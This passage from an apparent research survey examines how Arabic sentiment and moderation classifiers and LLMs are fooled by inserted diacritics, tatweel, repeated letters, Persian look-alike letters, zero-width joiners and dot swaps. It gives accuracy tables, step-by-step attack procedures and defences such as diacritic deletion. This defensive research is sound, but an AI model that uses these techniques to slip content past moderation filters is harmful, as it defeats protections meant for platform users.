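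| Spelling | Reading | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 | Piece 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| كاتب | either word | كاتب | | | | |
| كاتِب | "writer" | كا | ت | kasra | ب | |
| كَاتِب | "writer" | ك | fatha | ات | kasra | ب |
| كَاتَب | "he corresponded" | ك | fatha | ات | fatha | ب |
| كُاتْب | none | ك | damma | ات | sukun | ب |

None of the marked spellings shares a piece with the unmarked one. The piece ات is also misleading, because it is the usual ending of feminine plurals and this word is not plural. The first mark takes the word from one piece to four, and the second adds only one more. An attacker therefore needs about one mark per word, and whether the mark is correct makes little difference to the tokenizer.

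If the vocabulary has no entry for a mark, the whole word becomes the unknown token. This probably happens in CAMeLBERT. According to *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*, its developers built the vocabulary from text they had stripped of diacritics, so it should contain no marks. All four marked spellings in the table would then become this same token, as would every other marked word.

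Multilingual tokenizers do have entries for the marks, and they split marked words into many pieces. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, counted the tokens for a fully marked Quran verse of nine words:

| Tokenizer | Tokens with diacritics | Tokens without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 62 | 28 | 2.2 |
| mBERT | 47 | 12 | 3.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 77 | 26 | 3.0 |

Removing the accents from a Spanish sentence saved only one token in each of these tokenizers. In the Arabic verse, mBERT still treated three of the nine words as unknown after the diacritics were removed. The cause is probably alif wasla (ٱ, U+0671), a variant of alif common in Quran editions, which begins three of the verse's words. Unicode classes alif wasla as a letter, so deleting combining marks leaves it in place.

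### The attack on five sentiment classifiers

Alajmi and colleagues inserted various diacritics into tweets, using a method from an earlier study of spam classifiers. They do not say whether the diacritics had to be correct. Their example has diacritics on five of its six words. Most are right, but the word for "time" appears as وَقَتُ where the grammar requires وَقْتَ. The attack therefore seems to mix correct and incorrect diacritics.

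| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Minimum success rate | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 92 | 98% | 15% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 80 | 84% | 15.5% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 42 | 48% | 10% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 29 | 31% | 33% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 5 | 5% | 28.5% |

A perturbation rate of 15%, or roughly one mark per word, flipped almost all of AraBERT's correct labels. The tweets given to MARBERT received nearly twice as many marks for their length, so a weaker attack cannot explain its good result.

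Fragmentation alone cannot explain AraBERT's 2% accuracy. Even if every word became the unknown token, the classifier would still be right about half the time, so accuracy must be this low because the tweets were tailored to the model. A user who adds diacritics to a post without seeing the classifier's output should therefore fool it much less than 98% of the time.

### Restoring the original tweets

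Anyone can undo this attack completely, because the original tweets contained no diacritics, as Alajmi and colleagues mention in describing their data. Let *D* be a function that deletes all diacritics from a text. For an original tweet *x*, there is nothing to delete, so

*D*(*x*) = *x*

The altered tweet *x′* consists of *x* plus inserted diacritics, so

*D*(*x′*) = *x*

A classifier *f* that receives *D*(*x′*) therefore receives exactly the original tweet, and

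*f*(*D*(*x′*)) = *f*(*x*)

This holds for every tweet and every model. With the deletion, accuracy under attack would be the same as before the attack, at 94% for AraBERT, 95% for CAMeLBERT, 87% for mBERT, 94% for XLM-T and 99% for MARBERT. The deletion requires no training and does not change unaltered tweets. Retraining AraBERT on altered examples raised its accuracy under this attack only from 2% to about 23%.

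The argument holds only if *D* covers every mark the attacker can insert and runs before any step that depends on whole words, such as segmentation. Those marks include dagger alif, which AraBERT's cleaning function replaces with a space. The section on normalization covers texts that originally had diacritics.

The attacked tweets almost certainly did not go through AraBERT's recommended cleaning function, which would have deleted the ordinary vowel marks and kept accuracy close to 94%. The 2% figure therefore describes AraBERT without that step. Real systems can also lack it, because the cleaning function comes in a separate software package. A programmer who downloads only the model and its tokenizer gets a working classifier with no protection against added diacritics.

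### Why MARBERT lost so little

One possible explanation is MARBERT's training on a billion tweets, although its developers had removed the diacritics from them. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that this exposure to noisy text helped MARBERT against letter replacements, and the same could apply to diacritics. However, XLM-T was also trained on tweets, yet it lost 29 points.

The tokenizer settings fit the results better:

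| Model | Lowercasing | Accent option | Added diacritics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | on | unset | deleted |
| AraBERT | off | unset | kept |
| CAMeLBERT | off | off | kept |
| mBERT, cased version | off | unset | kept |
| XLM-T | no BERT normalizer | no BERT normalizer | kept |

The Hugging Face user malmarjeh provides a copy of AraBERT v0.2's settings in *transformer / tokenizer_config.json*. The accent option is unset, as in MARBERT. An unset accent option follows the lowercase option, which differs between the two models, so they handle diacritics in opposite ways. Hugging Face's code turns lowercasing on for uncased mBERT and off for cased mBERT. The team probably used the cased version, since mBERT fell to 45%.

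MARBERT, the only model whose tokenizer deletes diacritics, is thus the only one that hardly reacted to them. But its tokenizer settings should have prevented any loss, and it lost five points. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If the team tested about 115 altered tweets, as its figures for the retrained models suggest, MARBERT mislabelled about seven, whereas an error rate of 1% would produce about one.

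The altered tweets may have been harder to classify than the rest, or Alajmi and colleagues may have used a different tokenizer. They write that they tokenized the text with SentencePiece, which XLM-T uses but the four BERT models do not. If they replaced MARBERT's own tokenizer, its settings can't explain MARBERT's resistance, and the cause is unknown. Comparing the token IDs that their tokenizer produces for an original and an altered tweet would settle this.

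Switching on accent stripping would protect AraBERT from added diacritics too, but it would also turn أ and إ into ا in every text. Many common words would then have spellings that are rare in its training data. Deleting only the diacritics avoids this problem.

The four models that keep diacritics differ widely, possibly in part because of their vocabularies. *ARBERT & MARBERT* reports about 5,000 Arabic pieces for mBERT, 14,000 for XLM-R (whose tokenizer XLM-T uses) and 60,000 for AraBERT. A tokenizer with few Arabic pieces splits many ordinary words too, so the network learns to work with fragments. AraBERT usually receives whole words, so it would be affected more when a diacritic stops a word from matching its vocabulary entry. Nobody has tested this explanation on the five classifiers.

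### Nine language models at three levels of diacritization

Inoue and colleagues studied nine large language models, which are much bigger than BERT-type classifiers and answer in words. Five are Arabic-centred (AceGPT-v2, ALLaM, Fanar, Jais and Jais 2), three are multilingual (Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3), and the ninth is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The team gave each model the same texts without diacritics, with the writers' own diacritics, and with full diacritics.

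The scores in the following table are averages over three benchmarks, in per cent. The fertility figures come from a separate collection of texts.

| Model | Vocabulary entries with a diacritic | Fertility: none | Fertility: natural | Fertility: full | Score: none | Score: natural | Score: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-v2 | 77 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 46.4 |
| ALLaM | 954 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
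| Fanar | 55 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 58.6 |
| Jais | 7 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Jais 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 50.4 |
| Aya Expanse | 13 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 77 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 | 83 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.5 |

Adding full diacritics multiplied GPT-4o's fertility (tokens per word) by 2.6 and Jais 2's by more than five. The two Jais tokenizers split each mark into bytes, so their tokens average less than one character. Longer sequences take up more of a model's input limit and require more computation.

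The fertility figures for natural diacritics look high for text with only a few marks because nearly every word in the test collection must have had at least one. Jais 2 split only 0.1% of the words into the same number of pieces with their natural diacritics as without them, and a word without marks cannot change. If only 1.3% of words have diacritics, as in news, GPT-4o's fertility would rise only from 2.4 to about 2.42.

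Inoue and colleagues also compared the pieces themselves using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct pieces that two versions of a word share, divided by the number that occur in either. In the table of spellings above, كَاتِب and كَاتَب have a similarity of 4/5, while كَاتِب and كاتب have a similarity of 0. For GPT-4o, the average similarity to the unmarked word was 0.32 with natural diacritics and 0.10 with full ones. For ALLaM, it was 0.13 and 0.01, although ALLaM split words into the fewest pieces. ALLaM's tokenizer keeps many words whole, so adding a single mark can leave a word with none of its original pieces.

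The researchers then followed 3,000 words through the layers of the open models. At the first layer, the vectors for unmarked and fully marked words were the least alike of all the pairs they compared. In the middle layers, the vectors pointed in almost the same direction. But the vectors of unrelated words also point in similar directions at that depth, so this does not prove that the models had recognized the words.

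### What the marks did to the answers

The three benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. ArabicMMLU draws on school exams, ArabCulture tests everyday knowledge about 13 Arab countries, and AraTrust tests whether a model's answers are trustworthy. The instructions were in English, and the team changed the diacritics only in the Arabic questions, answer options and accompanying passages. The team gave the models no worked examples. For the open models, it took the option with the highest probability as the answer.

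The averages over the nine models, in per cent, were as follows:

| Questions | Number | No diacritics | Natural | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU, all | 14,455 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 54.7 |
| ArabicMMLU, with natural diacritics | 2,437 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 55.5 |
| ArabCulture, all | 3,482 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 41.8 |
| ArabCulture, with natural diacritics | 599 | 48.7 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
| AraTrust, all | 522 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 72.0 |
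| AraTrust, with natural diacritics | 84 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 77.1 |

Adding full diacritics lowered the scores significantly in 23 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. Jais's scores fell the most. On questions that originally had some diacritics, it lost 14 points on ArabicMMLU, 10 on ArabCulture and 26 on AraTrust compared with the natural spelling. GPT-4o lost about one point each on ArabicMMLU and ArabCulture and none on AraTrust.

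Removing the natural diacritics significantly changed scores in only five combinations of model and benchmark. Scores fell for Aya Expanse and Llama on ArabicMMLU and for Fanar and Jais on ArabCulture, and rose for AceGPT on ArabicMMLU.

On questions with natural diacritics, five models did better on average with the marks than without them, two did equally well and two did worse. The mean benefit was 0.4 points, which is less than the 1.2 points that a single answer is worth on AraTrust, with its 84 such questions.

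### Why a few marks help and many hurt

Writers add isolated diacritics where the context leaves a word ambiguous. In ArabCulture and AraTrust, fewer than 2% of words have any diacritics, and those that do usually have one. Each mark gives the model information it would otherwise have to infer, and the unmarked words keep their familiar tokens. Full diacritization marks nearly every word, including unambiguous ones, so familiar tokens disappear from almost the whole text.

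Those pieces matter because a model learns a word's meaning from many encounters with it, and diacritics spread those encounters over several spellings. In *Neural Arabic Text Diacritization* (2019), adding diacritics to the Arabic training text for machine translation raised the number of distinct words from 224,000 to 402,000. After the text was split into subword pieces, the count rose from 32,000 to 186,000. Translation improved over text without diacritics when the model received letters and diacritics as two parallel sequences, so the marks were evidently useful once they no longer changed the pieces.

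Fragmentation alone cannot explain the loss in score. Across the nine models that Inoue and colleagues tested, the number of pieces per word with full diacritics has a correlation of only about 0.2 with the loss. AceGPT-v2 and Llama 3.1 have identical tokenizer statistics, but with full diacritics AceGPT-v2 lost 7.5 points and Llama lost 12.4. GPT-4o used more pieces per word than either and lost only 0.7. A model's training and capability must also matter.

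Mistakes in the diacritics may also have contributed. The program that fully diacritized the questions gets 88.9% of words right, so about one word in nine had a wrong mark. If the errors were independent, only 31% of ten-word questions would be free of them. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Like the attack on the tweets, the experiment tested a mix of mostly correct diacritics and some wrong ones, so we can't tell from it what perfect diacritization would do. But GPT-4o answered the same questions almost as well as before, so the errors can't have made many of them unanswerable.

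ArabicMMLU already contains many natural diacritics. They appear on 19% of its words, with an average of 3.1 marks each, and all of these words are in about 17% of the questions. Those questions must be heavily marked, yet removing the marks changed the average score by only 0.3 points, while automatic diacritization lowered it by 10. Perhaps the original marks are mostly in reading passages and quotations, and the question itself and the answer options are unmarked. Dense diacritics would then do the most harm in the words on which the answer depends.

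A tokenizer trained on text with diacritics could in principle learn pieces for common marked words. In *AraToken*, Kashirskiy, Lipinski and Makarov (2025) trained several tokenizers on Arabic Wikipedia and web text, with diacritics either kept or dropped. Keeping them raised fertility from 1.350 to 1.415 with one common method and from 1.311 to 1.340 with another. Keeping diacritics therefore adds few tokens in everyday text, where diacritics are rare, but these results don't measure how the tokenizers would split a fully marked post.

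### What deletion loses

Deleting diacritics makes words that differ only in those marks look the same. Inoue and colleagues distinguish lexemic diacritics, which separate different words such as *kātib* and *kātab*, from inflectional diacritics, which separate forms of the same word, such as *kātibu* ("the writer") and *kātibun* ("a writer") as the subject of a sentence. A sentiment label will rarely depend on an inflectional ending.

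Other lost distinctions can affect a label. Arabic forms many words by fitting different vowels around the same consonants. For example, قَتَلَ means "he killed" and قُتِلَ means "he was killed", but both are written قتل without diacritics. A classifier that detects praise of violence may need to distinguish the two meanings. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026), a study of how tokenizers handle Arabic word structure, removed the diacritics from its MSA and Egyptian test texts to match everyday writing, and notes that this hides any contrast that depends only on short vowels or doubled consonants.

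Gorman and Pinter argue against deleting diacritics in most cases. They note that accents distinguish words in languages such as Greek, where νόμος means "law" and νομός means "county". They also point to language models that handle text with diacritics badly because their developers removed the marks from the training data. Their paper is an opinion piece about language processing in general and includes no experiments on Arabic classifiers or attacks.

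Whether the objection applies depends on the model. AraBERT, CAMeLBERT and MARBERT were pre-trained on text without diacritics, so they did not learn what the marks mean. Unless they learn this during fine-tuning, deleting the marks removes no information they could have used.

Large language models can use some of the information in diacritics, but deleting them would also help these models more than it hurts if attackers are a concern. In Inoue and colleagues' experiment, removing natural diacritics lowered the average score over all questions from 62.8% to 62.7%. Adding full diacritics lowered it to 56.2%, and deleting them would restore it to 62.7%, because the letters are the same. For Llama, deletion would recover 12.3 points.

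A system that keeps diacritics must also handle letters that carry both a shadda and a vowel mark, because the two marks can be stored in either order and readers cannot see the difference. Gorman and Pinter found the word عدّة ("number") encoded in one order in a treebank and in the other in a set of broadcast transcripts. Unicode's canonical order puts the vowel mark first, although people customarily type the shadda first. Converting all text to the same Unicode normalization form, in training and in use, removes the difference and keeps both marks.

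## Tatweel, repeated letters and alternative letter forms

Software can delete tatweel as easily as diacritics, without changing any letters. Repeated letters, alternative letter forms and look-alike characters are harder to undo because they are letters themselves, so a program has to determine whether each one belongs in the word.

### Where tatweel fits

Tatweel alone is not evidence of an attack, because it has ordinary uses. Typesetters use it to fill lines, and writers use it to emphasize a word or decorate a heading. It also occurs in a few fixed spellings, such as هـ, the abbreviation that marks a year as belonging to the Islamic calendar, where the tatweel gives the ه its joining shape.

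Tatweel appears as a loose dash after a letter that doesn't join to the next one, such as د or ر. The word وزارة ("ministry") has no joins, so an attacker can't disguise it this way. Tatweel between ل and ا breaks up the combined shape لا, which readers may notice.

If a word has *j* joins and the attacker puts between 0 and *k* tatweels into each, the number of altered spellings is

(*k* + 1)^*j* − 1

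With at most five tatweels per join, جميل ("beautiful") has 6³ − 1 = 215 altered spellings, and the sentence هذا كتاب جميل, which has six joins, has 46,655. Without a limit on the number of tatweels, there are infinitely many. A keyword list therefore can't contain every variant, and a filter that searches for the exact string جميل misses جميـل, which has a single tatweel.

A single tatweel also keeps a subword tokenizer from matching the whole word, and further ones mostly add more pieces. An attacker could even add several hundred tatweels to the opening words of a post to push its ending past a BERT-type model's 512-piece limit, although readers would certainly notice.

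All of this follows from the encoding, but no published experiment appears to have measured how often tatweel changes an Arabic classifier's label. None of the six attacks by Alajmi and colleagues inserts tatweel. Researchers may have neglected tatweel because developers routinely delete it, as in *Arabic Language Sentiment Analysis on Health Services* (2017) and in an offensive-language system described in *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection* (2020).

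The closest comparison to a tatweel attack is the attack that adds diacritics, since both insert non-letter characters into words. AraBERT might lose much of its accuracy to tatweel too if a developer omits its cleaning function. MARBERT could do worse than it did against diacritics, because its tokenizer deletes diacritics but not tatweel. A tester could check both predictions in an afternoon.

### Repeated letters

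The spellings جميـــل and جمييييل each add three characters to جميل. The first only widens the word, while the second imitates a drawn-out pronunciation, like "beauuutiful". Repetition also works in words with no joined letters, where tatweel does not, so دار ("house") can become داااار.

*Subjective Sentiment Analysis for Arabic Newswire Comments* (2019) describes repeated letters as a form of exaggeration, and *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey of the field, describes them as a way to emphasize and express sentiment. Both describe reducing the repeated letters to one, so that the classifier treats the long and short spellings as the same word. This undoes the attack but also removes the emphasis. Losing the emphasis seldom matters when the classifier only chooses between positive and negative, since an emphatic "beautiful" is still positive. It matters more when the classifier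 grades the strength of an opinion or separates neutral posts from emotional ones. Laughter is affected most, because ههههه ("hahaha") becomes the single letter ه.

Reducing every run to one letter also damages correct words. *CANDLE* (Alasmary, Nono and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated letters in Arabic, gives the example of المملكة ("the kingdom"), which becomes الملكة ("the queen") when it loses one م. In the study's collection of edited news, 69% of sentences (335,062 of 488,571) contain a doubled letter.

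Runs of three or more identical letters are a much better sign of elongation. In the same collection of about 17 million words, Alasmary and colleagues found only 53 words with such runs, and only six were correct. One valid example is تتتابع ("follow in succession"), which adds a grammatical prefix to a word that already begins with two ت.

AraBERT's cleaning function shortens long runs of a repeated letter to two, so it leaves المملكة intact. But it turns جمييييل into جمييل, which still differs from the normal spelling. If an attacker writes جمييل to begin with, the function doesn't change it.

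Alasmary and colleagues measured the effect of natural repetition on tokenizers, using 142,280 sentences from Saudi web forums. They compared the original posts with versions in which two large language models had independently produced the same corrected spelling. The fertility figures are pieces per word:

| Tokenizer | Corrected spelling | Original posts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 1.27 | 1.46 | 14.5% |
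| Aranizer | 1.28 | 1.43 | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 11.4% |
| Jais | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10.9% |
| Command-R+ | 2.03 | 2.24 | 10.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 8.1% |
| GPT-2 | 5.36 | 5.62 | 4.9% |

As with diacritics, repetition affects ALLaM's tokenizer most because that tokenizer keeps many Arabic words whole, whereas GPT-2's already splits nearly every Arabic word into small pieces. These figures are averages over posts in which many words have normal spelling, so the effect on an elongated word must be larger. They measure only the number of pieces, and the study did not test whether the repetition changed any model's answers.

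Laatyaoui and Saber come closest to measuring the effect of repeated letters on an Arabic classifier. In one variant of their attack, they added an alif to the end of the most important word in each book review. This repeats a letter in words that already end in alif, such as شكرا ("thanks"), which becomes شكراا, but adds a new letter to most other words. Accuracy fell from 74.08% to 72.35%, an attack success rate of 2.3%. The drop was probably small because the classifier had been pre-trained on English and its tokenizer already split Arabic words into very small pieces. An Arabic model that normally receives whole words could be affected more.

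Readers overlooked 69% of the added alifs, compared with 33% of the replaced letters. The percentages fit 22 of 32 additions and 6 of 18 replacements, so the samples were small, but the difference is plausible because people who see drawn-out words every day have little reason to notice an extra alif.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, including Persian but not Arabic. When they repeated letters in the English questions, the models lost an average of 21% of their original accuracy. The loss ranged from 8% with the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, to 36% with that of Qwen-3.

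These percentages don't carry over to Arabic. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), a study of 27 languages, found that the effect of splitting the same text in unusual ways varies greatly with the language, the model and the task. A model that handles "beauuutiful" may therefore still fail on جمييييل. The study also found that stronger models are not automatically more robust.

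### Hamza, ya and ta marbuta

*A System for Extracting Sentiment from Large-Scale Arabic Social Data* (2015) reports that informal writers commonly confuse three sets of letters: alif with and without hamza, ي and ى, and ة and ه. Attackers who swap these letters make the same substitutions as ordinary users, so readers who see هذه قصه جميله instead of هذه قصة جميلة ("this is a beautiful story") are unlikely to suspect an attack.

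Attackers have limited opportunities for such swaps, however, because the ي/ى and ة/ه swaps look natural only at the end of a word, and the hamza swap mainly at the beginning. The sentence هذا كتاب جميل has no natural place for any of them.

The writing guidelines in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) treat these swaps as normal dialect spelling unless they affect readability or meaning. They also list علماؤهم, علماءهم and علمائهم as variant spellings of "their scholars". In MSA, the spelling depends on the word's grammatical case. The dialects have no case endings, so dialect writers may use any of the three.

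Context usually tells readers which word a writer meant. One example in the guidelines is the Egyptian greeting إزيك يا على ("how are you, Ali"). Taken literally, its last word is "on", but nobody greets a preposition. A classifier may have more trouble, because many swaps produce another real word:

| Spelling | Meaning | Alternative spelling | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| علي | Ali, a name | على | "on" |
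| كرة | "ball" | كره | "hatred" |
| كتابة | "writing" | كتابه | "his book" |
| إعلام | "media" | أعلام | "flags" |

Both words in the last pair become اعلام when a writer omits the hamza. The second pair could affect a label directly. Many people write كره القدم (literally "hatred of the foot") for كرة القدم ("football"). If the tokenizer has a piece for كره, the network receives the vector for "hatred" in a post about sport.

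Unlike tatweel, which breaks a word into unfamiliar fragments, a swap of this kind can replace the word with a familiar but wrong one. Altıntaş and colleagues observed the effect in English. When they changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the 14 models failed, although both words had their own tokens.

*Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred language model, lists ة written as ه among the user misspellings that change meaning, and describes robustness training examples that include it.

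Not every swap causes trouble, because tokenizer vocabularies include frequent misspellings too. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web text full of the typo "teh" is likely to have a single token for it. By the same reasoning, MARBERT's vocabulary, which comes from tweets, probably contains common words with ه in place of ة. AraBERT was trained on more edited news, so its vocabulary probably contains fewer of them.

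MARBERT deletes hamza marks, which removes the difference between أ, إ and ا. But this doesn't merge the three spellings of "their scholars", which become علماوهم, علماءهم and علمايهم.

Nobody seems to have measured these swaps separately on Arabic classifiers. Alajmi and colleagues give an example of their phonetic attack in which الصديق ("the friend") becomes ألصديق, with an incorrect hamza. But the same sentence also has an extra alif in another word, and they report only the combined effect of all such changes.

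### Letters borrowed from Persian and Urdu

Persian and Urdu use the Arabic script with some code points of their own. Several of these characters look like Arabic letters in certain positions:

| Arabic letter | Look-alike | Where they look the same |
|---|---|---|
| ك (U+0643) | Persian ک (U+06A9) | At the start and in the middle of a joined group |
| ي (U+064A) | Persian ی (U+06CC) | At the start and in the middle |
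| ى (U+0649) | Persian ی (U+06CC) | At the end and standing alone |
| ه (U+0647) | Urdu ہ (U+06C1) | At the end and standing alone, in many fonts |
| ة (U+0629) | Urdu ۃ (U+06C3) | At the end and standing alone, in many fonts |

An attacker can write the running example as هذا کتاب جمیل, with the Persian letters ک and ی. This replaces two of its 13 characters, a perturbation rate of 15%, but the text looks the same on screen. A keyword filter misses both words. Unicode normalization does not reverse the change, because Unicode treats the Persian characters as separate letters with no mapping to the Arabic ones.

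Like tatweel, such characters don't prove bad intent on their own. *A System for Extracting Sentiment from Large-Scale Arabic Social Data* describes the two Urdu characters as common in informal Saudi writing.

The damage should depend on the languages in a model's training data. An Arabic-only tokenizer may have no useful entry for کتاب. But کتاب is the normal Persian spelling of "book", so for a multilingual model such as mBERT or XLM-T, the substitution may produce a word that appeared in the training data with the same meaning. Nobody has tested this on the five classifiers.

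Altıntaş and colleagues tested the reverse case, Persian questions typed on an Arabic keyboard. Their models lost 43% of their accuracy on average, with losses ranging from 25% to 55%. The average is twice the loss from repeated letters in English. Some of this loss may come from changes that readers can see, because a standard Arabic keyboard lacks four Persian letters and typists have to replace them. The Persian test has only 40 questions, so small differences between tokenizers mean little.

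Larger models may not solve the problem. Altıntaş and colleagues trained versions of a model with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer. Averaged over all perturbation types, performance fell by 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively.

### Presentation forms and invisible joiners

An attacker can also rewrite every letter of a word in presentation forms, the old code points for a letter's positional shapes. NFKC normalization undoes this but leaves the Persian letters unchanged.

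*TokSuite* tested models on English text written in decorative Unicode characters, such as circled letters. Thirteen of the models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy, while XGLM, the only one whose tokenizer applies NFKC, lost 11%. But on Persian typed with an Arabic keyboard, where NFKC cannot help, XGLM lost 41%, close to the average.

Models probably differ in a similar way on Arabic presentation forms. AraBERT, MARBERT, CAMeLBERT and mBERT are vulnerable unless an earlier step converts the text, because their normalizer does not apply NFKC. XLM-T may be protected because its tokenizer is of the same general type as XGLM's.

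Attackers can also insert invisible joining controls instead of replacing characters. The zero width joiner, U+200D, makes letters take their joined forms, so it has no visible effect between letters that already join, such as the ج and م of جميل. The zero width non-joiner prevents joining, so it is invisible only between letters that don't join, such as the ا and ب of كتاب. With these two characters, an attacker can split almost any word in a keyword filter's input without changing how the word looks.

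The BERT normalizer deletes both characters by default, but many newer tokenizers keep them. In Altıntaş and colleagues' test, models lost an average of 24% of their accuracy when Persian text contained zero-width characters. The model with mBERT's tokenizer, which cleans up such characters, lost 9%, while the one with Qwen-3's, which keeps them, lost 38%. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost 19% even though that tokenizer also cleans them up, possibly because it replaces some with a space, which would still split a word in two.

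Standard Arabic spelling needs neither the zero-width joiner nor the zero-width non-joiner, so an Arabic system can delete both from words. It should keep the joiner in emoji, because some emoji depend on it. Persian spelling uses the non-joiner inside many ordinary words, so deleting it from Persian can damage correct text.

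## Swapping and removing letter dots

Changing a letter's dots replaces it with another letter, so a program has to work out which letter was there before. It can't undo the change by deleting characters, as it can with added diacritics, tatweels and invisible joiners.

Writers can swap a letter for another with the same basic shape, which turns كتاب ("book") into كباب ("kebab"), or remove the dots and leave the bare shapes, as in كٮاٮ. Unlike removal, which only withholds information, a swap gives the reader wrong information. The two edits also produce different tokens.

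### Letters that share a shape

Fifteen of the 28 letters have dots. Some share a shape with other letters only in certain positions:

| Letters | Shape without dots | Is the bare shape an everyday letter? |
|---|---|---|
| ب ت ث anywhere; ن ي at the start or in the middle | ٮ | No |
| ن at the end | ں | No |
| ي at the end | ى | Yes |
| ج ح خ | ح | Yes |
| د ذ | د | Yes |
| ر ز | ر | Yes |
| س ش | س | Yes |
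| ص ض | ص | Yes |
| ط ظ | ط | Yes |
| ع غ | ع | Yes |
| ف anywhere; ق at the start or in the middle | ڡ | No |
| ق at the end | ٯ | No |

For eight letters (ج, خ, ذ, ز, ش, ض, ظ and غ), removing the dots always gives another modern Arabic letter, so removal is the same edit as a swap. The other seven dotted letters usually become characters that modern Arabic doesn't use, which can turn the whole word into the unknown token. After a swap, the tokenizer instead splits the word into fragments or, if the result is a real word, may encode it as that word's own token. For example, swapping ي for ب in خير ("good") gives خبر ("news").

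Dot swaps can produce only a limited number of spellings of a word. In جميل ("beautiful"), the first letter has three possible forms and the third has five, which makes 3 × 5 − 1 = 14 altered spellings. The sentence هذا كتاب جميل has 449. A keyword filter could therefore list every dot-swapped variant of جميل, though it could not list every tatweel variant. For many words, however, the list of dot swaps would include innocent words.

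### An attack that changes one letter

Alshemali and Kalita presented their 2021 attack as the first character-level attack on models trained on Arabic. They took the idea from learners of Arabic, who often confuse letters that look alike. Their table has 13 groups of similar letters. Nine match the shapes above, but without regard to position. The other four pair ك with ل, ه with ة, and و with ؤ, and group ي with ى and ئ.

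The attack needs only the classifier's scores. It works as follows:

1. Rank the words by their Replace-1 scores and take the top word.
2. Replace each letter of that word with each similar letter, one replacement at a time, and store every result.
3. Discard results that occur in Gumar, a collection of Gulf Arabic texts, or in NUDAR, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and ask the classifier for a new score.
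5. Keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most.

A stronger version combines the two replacements that lower the score most. For the word ممتع ("enjoyable"), step 2 gives four candidates for ت, one for ع, and none for م, which belongs to no group. The whole attack needs about 66 queries for a 60-word review.

Step 3 keeps the alterations from changing the text's meaning, but it also weakens the attack. The filter is meant to exclude swaps such as خير to خبر, which may give the model a familiar word with the wrong meaning. Someone trying to get a post past a moderation system has no reason to apply this filter.

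Alshemali and Kalita attacked two classifiers of book reviews, a Bi-LSTM (a network that processes a text word by word in both directions) and a CNN (a network that detects short word patterns). They also attacked two classifiers of news topics, one based on BERT and the other on XLNet, a similar pre-trained model. They drew 1,280 test texts for each task.

| Classifier | Task | No attack | One letter in one word | Two letters in one word | One letter in each of five words | Two letters in each of five words |
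|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | Reviews | 80.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| CNN | Reviews | 82.0% | 61.1% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| BERT | News | 90.0% | 67.5% | 65.0% | – | – |
| XLNet | News | 92.1% | 75.0% | 72.5% | – | – |

Replacing one letter lowered the Bi-LSTM's accuracy by 25.5 points, an attack success rate of at least 32%. Reviews averaged 60 words, with four letters per word, so one replacement is a perturbation rate of only about 0.3%. Attacking four more words lowered accuracy by only six more points, presumably because the reviews still classified correctly after the first edit were those in which several words supported the rating.

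In one printed example, a reader says they gave up on a book because the story was so strange, and the classifier gives the review the lowest of four ratings. Replacing two letters turns غريبة ("strange") into the non-word غزينة and raises the rating to the highest, even though the review still contains the words for "I failed" and "I stopped".

Changing a second letter lowered the accuracy of the Bi-LSTM and the CNN by more than four additional points. This is unexpected because both models have a vocabulary of whole words and give every word outside it the same vector, so one non-word should do as much damage as any other. The likely reason is that the filter's two word collections differ from the models' vocabularies. Some candidates that passed the filter would then have had their own vectors, and changing two letters gave the attack more of these to choose from.

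The news results are surprising because the articles average 275 words and usually contain many clues to their topic. The results may also rest on little data. The four accuracies under attack are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if only 40 articles were tested. This would be very unlikely with 1,280 articles. With a sample of 40, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 15 points. The review accuracies are not all multiples of 2.5%.

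### Swapped letters and five pre-trained models

Alajmi and colleagues' visual attack replaced letters throughout a tweet with similar-looking ones. The last column of the table repeats the losses from their diacritics attack for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Minimum success rate | Perturbation rate | Points lost to diacritics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
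| AraBERT | 94% | 0% | 94 | 100% | 31% | 92 |
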